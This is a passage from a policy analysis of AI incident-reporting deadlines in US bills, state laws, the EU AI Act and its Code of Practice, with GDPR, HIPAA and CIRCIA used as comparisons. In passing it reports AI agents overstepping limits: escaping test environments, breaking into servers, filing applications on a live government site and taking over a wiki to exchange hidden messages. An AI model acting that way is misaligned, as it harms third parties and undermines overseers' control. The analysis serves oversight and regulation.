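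The deadline in Moran's bill runs from when the developer discovers an incident, with no separate period for judging its significance. But the developer can file an initial report and supplement it as more information comes in.

"Discovering" is as vague here as in California's law, and the longer list adds a difficulty because it includes capabilities, which usually come to light gradually, while an intrusion happens at a particular time. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can attack a power grid's control software. The model solves one practice task on Monday and three more on Thursday, and the following week an outside expert confirms that the method would work on real equipment. The developer could plausibly date its discovery to any of those days. Moran would have Commerce write the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers, academics and security officials, and a well-written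 threshold could settle the date, for instance by naming a test score.

Commerce would also have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the chairs of relevant committees of the most serious incidents, which include evidence that a model can improve itself. If the 48 hours start when the report arrives, Commerce would have to notify Congress within nine days of the incident's discovery. But Commerce must first decide that an incident is in the most serious class. If the 48 hours started only with that decision, Commerce could postpone its deadline by delaying the decision, just as a company can under a determination rule.

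Reporting under Moran's bill would also take time to begin, because Commerce would first have to designate the covered models, and the thresholds also require a round of consultation.

### Fifteen days, with testing left out

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident, the same deadline as California's. The bill is mainly about stopping dangerous models. According to Mandiner, AI companies would report incidents and failures to the government and prepare a formal response plan, with measures ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. A report on day 15 would be of little use for deciding whether to shut a model down, so the deadline does not suit the bill's purpose well unless the government hears of emergencies some other way.

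The bill excludes structured testing from the duty to report. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, so requiring them to report every failure they provoke would punish the companies that test hardest. California makes a similar exception for deception in tests.

But a broad exclusion would remove many of the incidents that have most worried federal officials. Anthropic's models filed visa applications on a live government website while the company was testing them, and the agencies wrote their October guide specifically for training and evaluation. The exclusion's scope would depend largely on whether an agent that leaves its test environment is still in a "test". The better reading is that it isn't, since a structured test is meant to contain the agent's behaviour, and a bill could say so in one sentence.

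### Deadlines for outside evaluators

Other proposals rely less on what companies report about themselves. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill among members of Congress, and *Politico* published it in October. Unlike New York's, the draft's 72-hour deadline applies to outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). These evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, regularly review each developer and its models, and report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the department within 72 hours. Developers would also have to report major safety incidents to Commerce, but Baker Botts mentions no deadline for those reports.

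A 72-hour rule for evaluators can't replace a deadline for developers, because the evaluator's duty covers dangers that may be about to cause harm, while the developer's covers things that have already gone wrong. An evaluator that finds during a March review that a model can escape its controls could warn the government before any escape. But if an agent escaped in May, between reviews, the evaluator might not know, and the government would depend on the developer to report it.

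An evaluator has one clear advantage in that it has less to lose from an unwelcome conclusion. A developer that classifies an event as an incident risks bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. An evaluator isn't reporting its own failure, though it risks its relationship with a client if the developer pays it.

The word "enumerated" probably narrows the duty considerably. According to Baker Botts, the draft would let the government block a model only if it could foresee a near-term catastrophe that caused over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. If the evaluators' reporting duty covers the same list, they will rarely report. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a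 rival House bill, and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Hashim and colleagues compare three stronger proposals. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first led with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have advanced models evaluated and block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues focus on testing and the power to block models, and give no reporting deadline for any of the three proposals.

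FRONTIER and MONITOR would have independent verification organizations evaluate models. MONITOR would also require government approval before release, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use.

Embedding government evaluators in AI companies would change incident reporting more than a shorter deadline would. An evaluator who sits with the safety team could hear of a strange log entry the same afternoon, long before the company's lawyers had decided whether the law required a report. The company would also find it difficult to claim later that it had not yet discovered the incident. But evaluators can't watch everything, and a company could still hide an awkward finding from them. If the law also required companies to report incidents and clearly defined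 which event starts the deadline, hiding the finding would itself be an offence.

The comparison below covers the federal measures that state some timing. The 72-hour bill that The Vanguard USA mentions is a separate Senate proposal on security incidents at the Defense Department's big AI contractors.

| Measure | Who reports to whom | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force demand | AI companies; no single recipient named | "Immediately", with no start event |
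| NIST, NSA and CISA guide (voluntary) | Companies to the public, where appropriate | "As early as feasible" |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers to Commerce | Seven days from discovery |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce to congressional leaders, for the gravest cases | 48 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | AI companies to the government | 15 days, structured testing excluded |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators to Commerce | 72 hours |
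| Senate bill on Pentagon suppliers | Large AI suppliers, on security incidents | 72 hours |

### What would happen to the state deadlines

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which included a federal duty to report critical safety incidents. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that for three years the draft would also have preempted, or displaced, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States would have kept their generally applicable laws and their authority over what happens at or after a model's deployment.

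Under that distinction, state reporting rules might cover some incidents and not others. If an agent escaped during training, the developer could argue that a state's reporting rule regulated development and no longer applied. If the same agent escaped from a customer's computer after release, the state could still demand a report. If an incident began in training but came to light after release, the developer and the state could dispute whether the rule applied.

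Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, made the usual case for preemption in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, warning against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". The argument is weaker for incident reports than for safety standards, because a company can send much the same short report to three offices but can't easily build one model to fifty specifications. The main problem with the patchwork is that different events start the reporting deadlines. During an emergency, a developer's lawyers have to work out separately when it "discovered" the incident for California and when it had a reasonable belief for New York and Illinois. Congress could spare them that by defining a single starting event, without abolishing the state reports.

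Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts. If those include New York's and Illinois's laws, a federal reporting duty on a different schedule could replace their 72-hour deadlines. Hashim worries more generally that passing the draft could prevent stronger regulation later.

By contrast, three proposals from late 2026 (SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act) would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Moran announced his bill without mentioning state law. A federal reporting duty with no preemption clause would normally apply alongside the state duties, because a company can comply with both.

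Even then, a federal rule could replace state deadlines with the states' consent, since all three states can designate a federal rule as equivalent to or stricter than their own. California could accept seven days in place of its 15 more easily than New York could accept seven days in place of 72 hours, although in the hospital case the report would come sooner under Moran's bill. Whether a rule is "stricter" depends on how it defines an incident and which event starts the clock, as well as on the length of the deadline. A law that spares only "stronger" state rules would raise the same dispute in court.

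For now, only state rules apply. Most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those parts would take effect in September 2028, by which time developers would have been reporting to New York and Illinois for 20 months.

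## Reporting deadlines in the EU AI Act and Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it doesn't set a deadline in days. The better-known limits of 15, 10 and 2 days come from Article 73, which covers different products and doesn't apply yet. A voluntary Code of Practice sets four deadlines for reports under Article 55. Three of them match Article 73's, which is probably why people confuse the two articles.

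### Separate duties for models and systems

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The company that develops such a model (the "provider") must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also report possible corrective measures and inform national authorities "as appropriate", according to the text quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal.

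Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. The provider normally reports an incident to the authorities of the country where it happened, who then have seven days to take appropriate measures.

A frontier developer can have reporting duties for both its model and a system it builds on that model. For example, if its recruitment tool rejects applicants across Europe because of their ethnicity, that could be a serious incident for both the tool and the underlying model. Both reports might go to the AI Office because, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it also oversees systems whose maker developed the underlying model.

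The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review. Article 55's schedule did not change, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

### The harms that count

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms, as listed in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025):

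- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition is much broader in most respects than those in California, New York and Illinois. A single hospital admission can qualify, and property damage counts even if nobody is hurt. However, unlike the states' definitions, it does not cover a model that deceives its developer without harming anyone.

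The wording is also loose, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism of undefined and vague terms. The Commission tries to clarify some of them in its draft guidance. Under the draft, a disruption is irreversible if, for example, it disables a power substation that can't be replaced for years or destroys patient records that can't be reconstructed. Rights infringements are reportable only if they interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale. Damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price, a test better suited to physical damage than to financial losses such as money taken from a bank account.

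The definition refers to AI systems, and the Act has no separate definition for models. The Commission acknowledges this in the draft and refers model developers to the Code of Practice and to its own guidelines on general-purpose models, which explain how it applies the term to these models.

### How the Code sets the number of days

Independent experts wrote the Code, and its Safety and Security chapter turns "without undue delay" into numbers. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set these deadlines for a signatory's first report:

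| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

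Developers have twice as long to report a death as to report a stolen model. The drafters presumably set the shortest deadlines for events that can still spread, because a government can sometimes contain a power failure or a cyberattack if it hears early enough.

The five-day deadline has no counterpart in Article 73, and it covers events that may not have harmed anybody yet. A signatory might argue that a harmless theft isn't a "serious incident", because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. But the deadline for exfiltration would then have little use, so the argument would probably fail.

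All four periods start when the signatory becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". Learning of the harm alone isn't enough. If a developer reads on 1 September that hackers have attacked a port, and finds in its own logs on 9 September that the hackers used its model, the report is due on 14 September, five days after the developer checked the logs.

A signatory must report a harm only if the model led to it, or if the signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that it did. This resembles the reasonable belief standard in New York and Illinois, but under the Code it is unclear whether that suspicion also starts the reporting period. Suppose a family tells a developer on 1 September that a relative who died had relied on its chatbot for medical advice. On 15 September, a review of the conversations makes it reasonably likely that the advice contributed to the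 death. If the family's message made the developer aware of the model's "involvement", the report was due on 11 September, before there were grounds for one. If "involvement" means a part in causing the death, the report is due on 25 September. The Code leaves this unclear, so a cautious developer would file by 11 September.

In the hospital example used for the state laws, the developer noticed on 3 June 2027 that its agent had escaped into the hospital's network. If that counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's deadline is 8 June. The deadline in New York and Illinois would be 15 June, because their reporting periods start only once there is evidence that the agent injured someone.

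The first report must include more than California requires. The signatory must describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the evidence that the model was involved and how the signatory responded, and recommend what the authorities should do. It may omit information it doesn't have if it records that the information is unavailable. It can leave the root cause to a later report, along with any connected patterns it has found, such as data on near misses. A near miss on its own doesn't require a report, though it may oblige the signatory to reassess its safety framework.

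Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. If a developer files its first report on 6 September, it owes an update by 4 October. If it resolves the incident on 10 October, the final report is due by 9 December. "Resolved" means the developer has taken measures to repair the harm where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for this work, so an incident can stay open indefinitely, but the developer has to keep filing updates.

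The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it doesn't define. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, also criticises the Code for leaving open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

### What binds a developer that hasn't signed

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the reporting deadlines. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainties and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The Chinese developer DeepSeek is also missing from the list.

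Signing the Code of Practice gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign lack that legal certainty, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) noted. However, the drafters wrote that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A developer that hasn't signed the Code is still bound by Article 55. It must show in some other way that it reports without undue delay, and the European Commission expects it to submit a report on how it intends to comply. Suppose Meta, which hasn't signed, takes 12 days to report a death involving one of its models. Meta could argue that this was not an undue delay, and the Commission would have to judge the facts, very likely with the Code's ten-day deadline in mind. A signatory that took 12 days would not automatically have broken the law either, but it would have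 a hard time explaining why it missed a deadline it had accepted.

The Code may also cover more models than the Act. Article 55's duties apply only once a company places a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Signatories to the Code promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the Code says includes development before release. This matters because developers test their most capable models internally first. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

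### When nobody knows yet what caused the harm

Article 73 handles uncertainty about causes more explicitly. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report immediately after it establishes a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. "In any event", it must report no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the serious incident. If t_c is the moment when the link becomes established or reasonably likely, and t_d the moment of awareness, the usual deadline is:

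t_r ≤ min(t_c, t_d + 15 days)

This is the capped form of deadline described in the first section. The provider has up to 15 days to judge causation and almost no time to file afterwards. If it reaches an answer early, it can't use the remaining days, as a Code signatory can.

The outer limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A widespread infringement is, roughly, a serious incident that breaks EU law and harms the shared interests of people in several member states. The limit for a death is ten days, and the duty to report at once begins when the provider or the deployer (the organisation using the system) suspects a causal relationship.

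In a hypothetical case, high-risk software that ranks emergency calls by urgency gives a stroke patient a low ranking on 1 March 2028. The ambulance arrives late, and the patient suffers lasting brain damage. The ambulance service tells the software's provider on 3 March. But ambulances were scarce that night, so the patient might have had to wait anyway. On 30 March, a medical review concludes that a correct ranking would probably have prevented the damage.

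The report is due on 18 March, 15 days after the provider became aware of the incident, even though the cause has not been established. The provider can file an incomplete report and finish it after the review. If its engineers had found on 8 March that an available ambulance would probably have been sent in time with a correct ranking, the report would have been due that day. If the patient had died on 1 March, the latest due date would have been 13 March, and the low ranking alone might have raised enough suspicion to require a report on 3 March.

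Awareness is better read as knowing about the harm and the system's possible part in it than as knowing the cause. A provider could object that an event is a "serious incident" only if the AI led to the harm, so the provider can't be aware of one before it knows the cause. But on that reading, the 15 days in the ambulance case would start on 30 March, when the report was due anyway, and the outer limit would never have any effect.

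Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before it investigates an incident by altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. A provider that wants to test a repair on the faulty software may therefore have to contact them well before the 15-day deadline.

### The Commission's draft guidance

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. It appears not to have published a final version, and at the end of May 2026 its consultation page, *AI Act* (2025), still offered only the draft. The draft covers only Article 73, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) points out, so a developer can't rely on it to interpret Article 55.

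The Commission proposes a "but-for" test for causation, under which the AI's failure caused the harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Indirect causes count, as when software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. Harm doesn't count if it came from users' unexpected errors or from a use that the provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen.

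If a provider doesn't know after two days whether a disruption to infrastructure is irreversible, the Commission wants an initial report anyway. This is sensible, since the provider may need weeks to find out whether it can repair a substation. However, the two-day limit may rarely apply, because Article 73 leaves most reporting to other EU laws where those laws impose equivalent duties on the provider. The Commission concludes that for AI used to run electricity, water or road traffic, the AI Act would require companies to report only rights infringements. Existing laws on infrastructure and cybersecurity already require notice of significant disruptions within 24 hours.

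The Commission would also give deployers 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident they have identified. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. Without such a rule, a provider could go months without learning of harm that its customers knew about.

### One system and one cause

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, 2026) object that the draft guidance assumes a single AI system, a single occurrence and a simple causal link to the harm. They cite fuel-pricing algorithms in Germany that reacted to one another and raised prices without an agreement between the sellers. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to each other and erased nearly a trillion dollars in market value within minutes. They want the guidance to state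 that harm can arise from interactions between systems.

The objection is partly right. The but-for test works well enough when two systems are both necessary for the harm, because removing either would have prevented it, so both providers would have to report. It works badly when fifty trading programs crash a market together and the crash would still have happened with any one of them removed. In that case, no provider would have to report.

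Interactions between systems also delay the reports that the test does require. A provider usually sees only its own system's logs, which may look normal while the harm builds up elsewhere. It might learn of its part only after investigators combine several companies' records. Authorities could ask all the providers involved for provisional reports and combine them, since clearer wording in the guidance wouldn't fix the delay. The high-risk duties have been postponed, so the Commission has at least another year to work this out.

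### The two reporting forms

The Commission has published separate forms for the two duties. The form for general-purpose models dates from 4 November 2025, and its fields follow the list of information in the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). act legal suggests that this form lacks an obvious field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. Like the California and New York statutes, the Code's list includes when the incident happened but not when the developer learned of its model's involvement.

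The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is better on dates. It has separate fields for the incident, its detection and the "manufacturer awareness date of reportability". The last is close to a determination date, since it seems to mean the date when the company realised it had to report. But Article 73's outer limits run from awareness of the incident, which may come earlier. If the Commission keeps the field, it should say in the final guidance that the deadlines don't run from this date, because providers will otherwise have some reason to think they do.

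The form also lets a provider close a case as a "non-reportable incident" and explain why. In the ambulance case, the provider could have used this option after filing on 18 March if the medical review had found that the ranking made no difference. This option makes early reporting less risky because the provider can correct its first suspicion. For a similar reason, the Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether that will hold in practice.

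### Fines and enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can fine a provider that breaches Article 55 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives the same EU maximum for missed Article 73 reports, once that duty applies.

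In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that orders to correct problems will outnumber major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a single penalty.

The Commission can also demand documents from developers and, if their answers are insufficient, evaluate a model itself. Regulators can interview employees during investigations, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Interviews and internal documents are probably the best evidence of when a company became aware of an incident.

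The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The requests covered model security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

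The office may also hear of unreported incidents from other people. Staff and contractors can use an anonymous whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model have their own complaints channel. The general complaints tool, open to any individual or organisation, excludes breaches of Article 55, so a member of the public can't use it to complain that a developer failed to report an incident.

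The new powers had an early test in September 2026, when a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages for two months. The Next Web points out that nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is unclear which of the Code's deadlines applied, if any. The five-day limit would apply only if the takeover counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. Otherwise, the Commission would have to decide whether OpenAI had delayed unduly. The Commission has not disclosed when it received the report.

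## When a company counts as having discovered an incident

California's deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, the EU Code's from becoming "aware" of a model's involvement, and New York's and Illinois's mainly from learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident happened. To work out its due date, a company also needs to know how certain it must be that an incident happened, whose knowledge counts as the company's, and whether the deadline can start running before anyone there has noticed anything.

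On the last point, lawyers distinguish actual knowledge (what a company knows) from constructive knowledge (what it would have known with reasonable care). A law based on constructive knowledge can treat a company as having discovered an incident that nobody there has heard of. None of the AI laws clearly does this. Older laws on data breaches and cyberattacks cover all three points in more detail, and a court or regulator judging a late AI report would probably look to them.

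### How certain the company must be

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to report breaches of personal data to a national regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. They needn't report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, gives the main official reading of "aware" in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). It considers a company aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data.

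A first alert usually doesn't provide that certainty, so the company may investigate for a short period before it counts as aware. Suppose a customer tells an online shop at 9 a.m. on Monday about a fraudulent email that lists his real purchases. The shop's engineers search the network and find evidence of an intruder at noon on Tuesday. The 72 hours start at noon on Tuesday and end at noon on Friday.

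Before those 72 hours start, the shop can investigate whether a breach happened, but it must use the 72 hours to judge how much risk the breach poses to its customers. Under separate EDPB guidelines, a company can give notice before it has finished assessing the risk. JD Supra concludes from this that companies probably can't gain time by arguing about when they became aware of a breach.

The company also doesn't need to be certain of every detail. If an employee loses a USB key with unencrypted data, the company may never learn whether a stranger read the data. It still becomes aware of a breach when it realises that the key is gone, because it has lost control of the data either way.

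The EDPB doesn't say how long a "short" investigation can last, though it expects most companies to finish soon after the first alert. In *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, a reply to the EDPB's consultation, Tavares called "aware" a bit vague and asked whether a company must prove when it became aware or can simply write down a date. It's a fair question, since the company controls most of the evidence.

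The EU may soon extend the 72-hour deadline. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving companies 96 hours and requiring them to report only breaches likely to cause a *high* risk, as Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus* explains. Companies would get an extra day, but they would also have to decide whether a high risk is likely, which is a harder question than the current one. The member states supported both changes in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The deadline is still 72 hours, and negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in July came from the same package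 of proposals but is separate.

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) uses a standard closer to New York's and Illinois's. A company covered by the act will have 72 hours to report from when it "reasonably believes" that a covered cyber incident has occurred. CISA, which is writing the detailed rule, accepts in its proposal that companies may first need "some limited time to conduct preliminary analysis" (quoted by JD Supra). The Defense Department requires less certainty from its contractors, who must report activities that "may have" occurred.

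CIRCIA also differs from the GDPR in what a company must believe before the clock starts. A covered incident has to be "substantial", which depends on factors such as how far it disrupts operations or threatens safety, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). If a company knows of an intrusion but has no reason yet to think it substantial, the clock arguably hasn't started. So the company can make at least a first judgement of seriousness before the 72 hours begin, whereas under the GDPR it has to do so within the 72 hours.

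CIRCIA's reporting duties are not yet in force. CISA proposed its rule in April 2024 and had 18 months to finish it, according to CISA's *CIRCIA NPRM Overview* (2024). It missed that deadline and then its targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). According to National Law Review, the rule will probably take effect in early 2027. The "reasonably believes" standard comes from the act, so it will probably stay in the final rule, but CISA could still change which companies and incidents the rule covers.

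Information technology is one of the act's 16 sectors, so the proposed rule would probably cover large AI developers. It would suit attacks on a developer better than attacks by a developer's agent, because it covers incidents that a company *experiences*. When an agent breaks into somebody else's network, the victim is the company that experiences the incident.

For an AI developer, the required degree of certainty matters most when the first evidence is an automated alert. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 agent actions a week and five turn out to be real incidents. A new flag then has a 0.5% chance of being real, which is hardly enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, but under a "may have occurred" standard the developer might have to report all 1,000. If an engineer then reads the agent's log and finds behaviour that turns out to be a real incident half the time, many people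 would call the belief reasonable, though few would say they were reasonably certain. None of these rules gives a percentage, so two careful companies with identical evidence could start counting towards the deadline on different days.

### Staff, contractors and reasonable diligence

HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health records, has the most precise definition of discovery among these laws. Hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations must notify affected patients no later than 60 days after discovering a breach. Under the federal regulation, an organisation discovers a breach on the first day it knows of the breach, or would have known of it "by exercising reasonable diligence", which is roughly the care that a prudent business would take to obey the law in the same circumstances.

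An organisation also counts as knowing about a breach if any of its workers or agents knows about it, other than the person who committed it. Without that exception, if a clerk secretly stole patient files, the hospital's reporting deadline would start running at the moment of the theft, even if nobody else knew.

If t_k is the first day on which any other worker or agent knows of the breach, and t_e is the first day on which reasonable diligence would have revealed it, then:

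t_d = min(t_k, t_e)

For example, a hospital laptop containing patient records disappears on 10 February 2027. A records clerk notices on 1 March but doesn't tell her manager until 20 March. The clerk's knowledge counts as the hospital's, so the hospital discovered the breach on 1 March and must notify patients by 30 April. But if a careful hospital would have checked its laptops weekly and noticed the loss by 17 February, the discovery date is 17 February and the deadline is 18 April.

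"Agent" here means someone who acts on the organisation's behalf and under its control. An outside billing firm might be an agent or an independent contractor, depending mostly on how much the hospital controls its work. Either way, the firm must tell the hospital about a breach it discovers, and a parallel provision in the eCFR uses the same definition of discovery for the firm. The hospital's deadline runs from the firm's discovery if the firm is an agent, but normally from when the firm tells the hospital if it is an independent contractor.

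The GDPR is more lenient towards companies that rely on contractors. A contractor that handles data for a company must report a breach to that company without undue delay, but the law sets no deadline in hours. The EDPB considers the company aware, in principle, only once the contractor has informed it.

Constructive knowledge doesn't start the GDPR's deadline either, but the EDPB achieves some of the same effect indirectly by saying that companies must act on any initial alert and find out whether a breach occurred. If a company delays and a breach did occur, a regulator may treat the delay as a failure to notify. A company that never received an alert, however, may not face a deadline yet.

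The AI laws are less specific. New York's and Illinois's refer to the developer "learning facts", which suggests that a person has to learn them. Whether those facts are enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred appears to be an objective question, so a developer couldn't delay the deadline by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion. Neither state specifies which employees' knowledge counts, and California doesn't define "discovering". US courts commonly attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, so one engineer's knowledge would probably be enough, though an outside contractor's may not be.

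### An unread alert, a contractor and a mailbox

No court or regulator appears to have applied these tests to a frontier developer, so the dates in the following cases are inferences from the wording of the rules. The cases use the GDPR and HIPAA only as models, since most agent incidents involve no health records and many involve no personal data. All of them use a 72-hour deadline, so that only the event that starts the deadline differs.

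In the first case, a monitor flags on 1 May that an agent has used a stolen password to enter another company's server. The alert sits in a queue until 29 May, when an engineer opens it and confirms the intrusion within the hour. Under either the EDPB's reading of "aware" or a reasonable belief standard, the reporting period most likely starts on 29 May and the report is due on 1 June. The EDPB might still fault the developer for leaving the alert unread for four weeks.

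Under these standards, a monitor's detection of the break-in can't start the reporting period, even if the monitor is an AI model that described the break-in correctly. HIPAA, for instance, counts what a "person" knows, and software isn't a person. But under HIPAA's reasonable diligence test, the period would probably start on about 2 May, because a careful company reads its monitor's alerts. The report would then be due on 5 May.

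The discovery date depends on how the monitor ranked the alert. If it was one of three severe alerts that week, a four-week delay is hard to excuse. If it was one of 10,000 unranked alerts, even careful staff might have missed it, though a regulator could reasonably ask why the developer relied on a monitor that its staff couldn't keep up with.

In the second case, a contractor is testing a model for the developer. On 3 August, the contractor's staff see the model's agent leave the test environment and enter an outside server. They tell the developer on 24 August. By analogy with the GDPR, the developer becomes aware on 24 August. The reasonable belief laws don't mention contractors, but the developer itself has to learn the facts, so 24 August is again more likely the date.

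Under HIPAA's approach, the discovery date depends on how the two companies work together. A contractor that runs the developer's own tests under its daily direction is probably an agent, so the clock starts on 3 August. An evaluator that chooses its own methods is probably not an agent, so the clock starts on 24 August unless a diligent developer would have asked for the results sooner. A developer may therefore get a later deadline by hiring independent evaluators, even though they are more credible than supervised ones. A contract clause requiring evaluators to report incidents to the developer within a day would prevent most of this delay, and legislators could require one.

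In the third case, an agent breaks into a company's server. On 1 September, the company writes to the developer's general support address and attaches logs showing the break-in, but a support worker first reads the message on 15 September. In a similar example from the EDPB, a third party gives a company clear evidence of a breach, and the EDPB says there is "no doubt" that the company is aware. But the EDPB doesn't discuss messages that nobody has opened. A regulator could choose either 1 September, when the evidence arrived, or 15 September, when someone read it, as the date of discovery.

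Under a reasonable belief standard, the company would count as having discovered the incident on 15 September if a support worker's knowledge counts. If it doesn't, the reporting period would start only when the message reaches someone who handles incidents. HIPAA avoids that dispute because any worker's knowledge is enough. Under a reasonable diligence standard, the date would probably be earlier, about 2 September, because a careful business would have read its mail by then.

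If an AI assistant answers the support mailbox, the victim might receive a reply within a minute while no employee learns of the break-in for months. Under a standard based purely on actual knowledge, the reporting deadline would not start until an employee learned of it. Developers can avoid this delay at little cost by publishing an address for incident reports and having a person check it every day. The EDPB similarly advises companies to send information about all security events to a designated person.

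| Case | GDPR-style awareness | Reasonable belief | HIPAA-style discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's alert of 1 May, first read on 29 May | 29 May | 29 May | About 2 May |
| Contractor knows on 3 August and tells the developer on 24 August | 24 August | Probably 24 August | 3 August if the contractor is an agent, otherwise probably 24 August |
| Victim's email of 1 September, first read on 15 September | 15 September, or 1 September if delivery is enough | 15 September | About 2 September |

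### Whether weak monitoring pays

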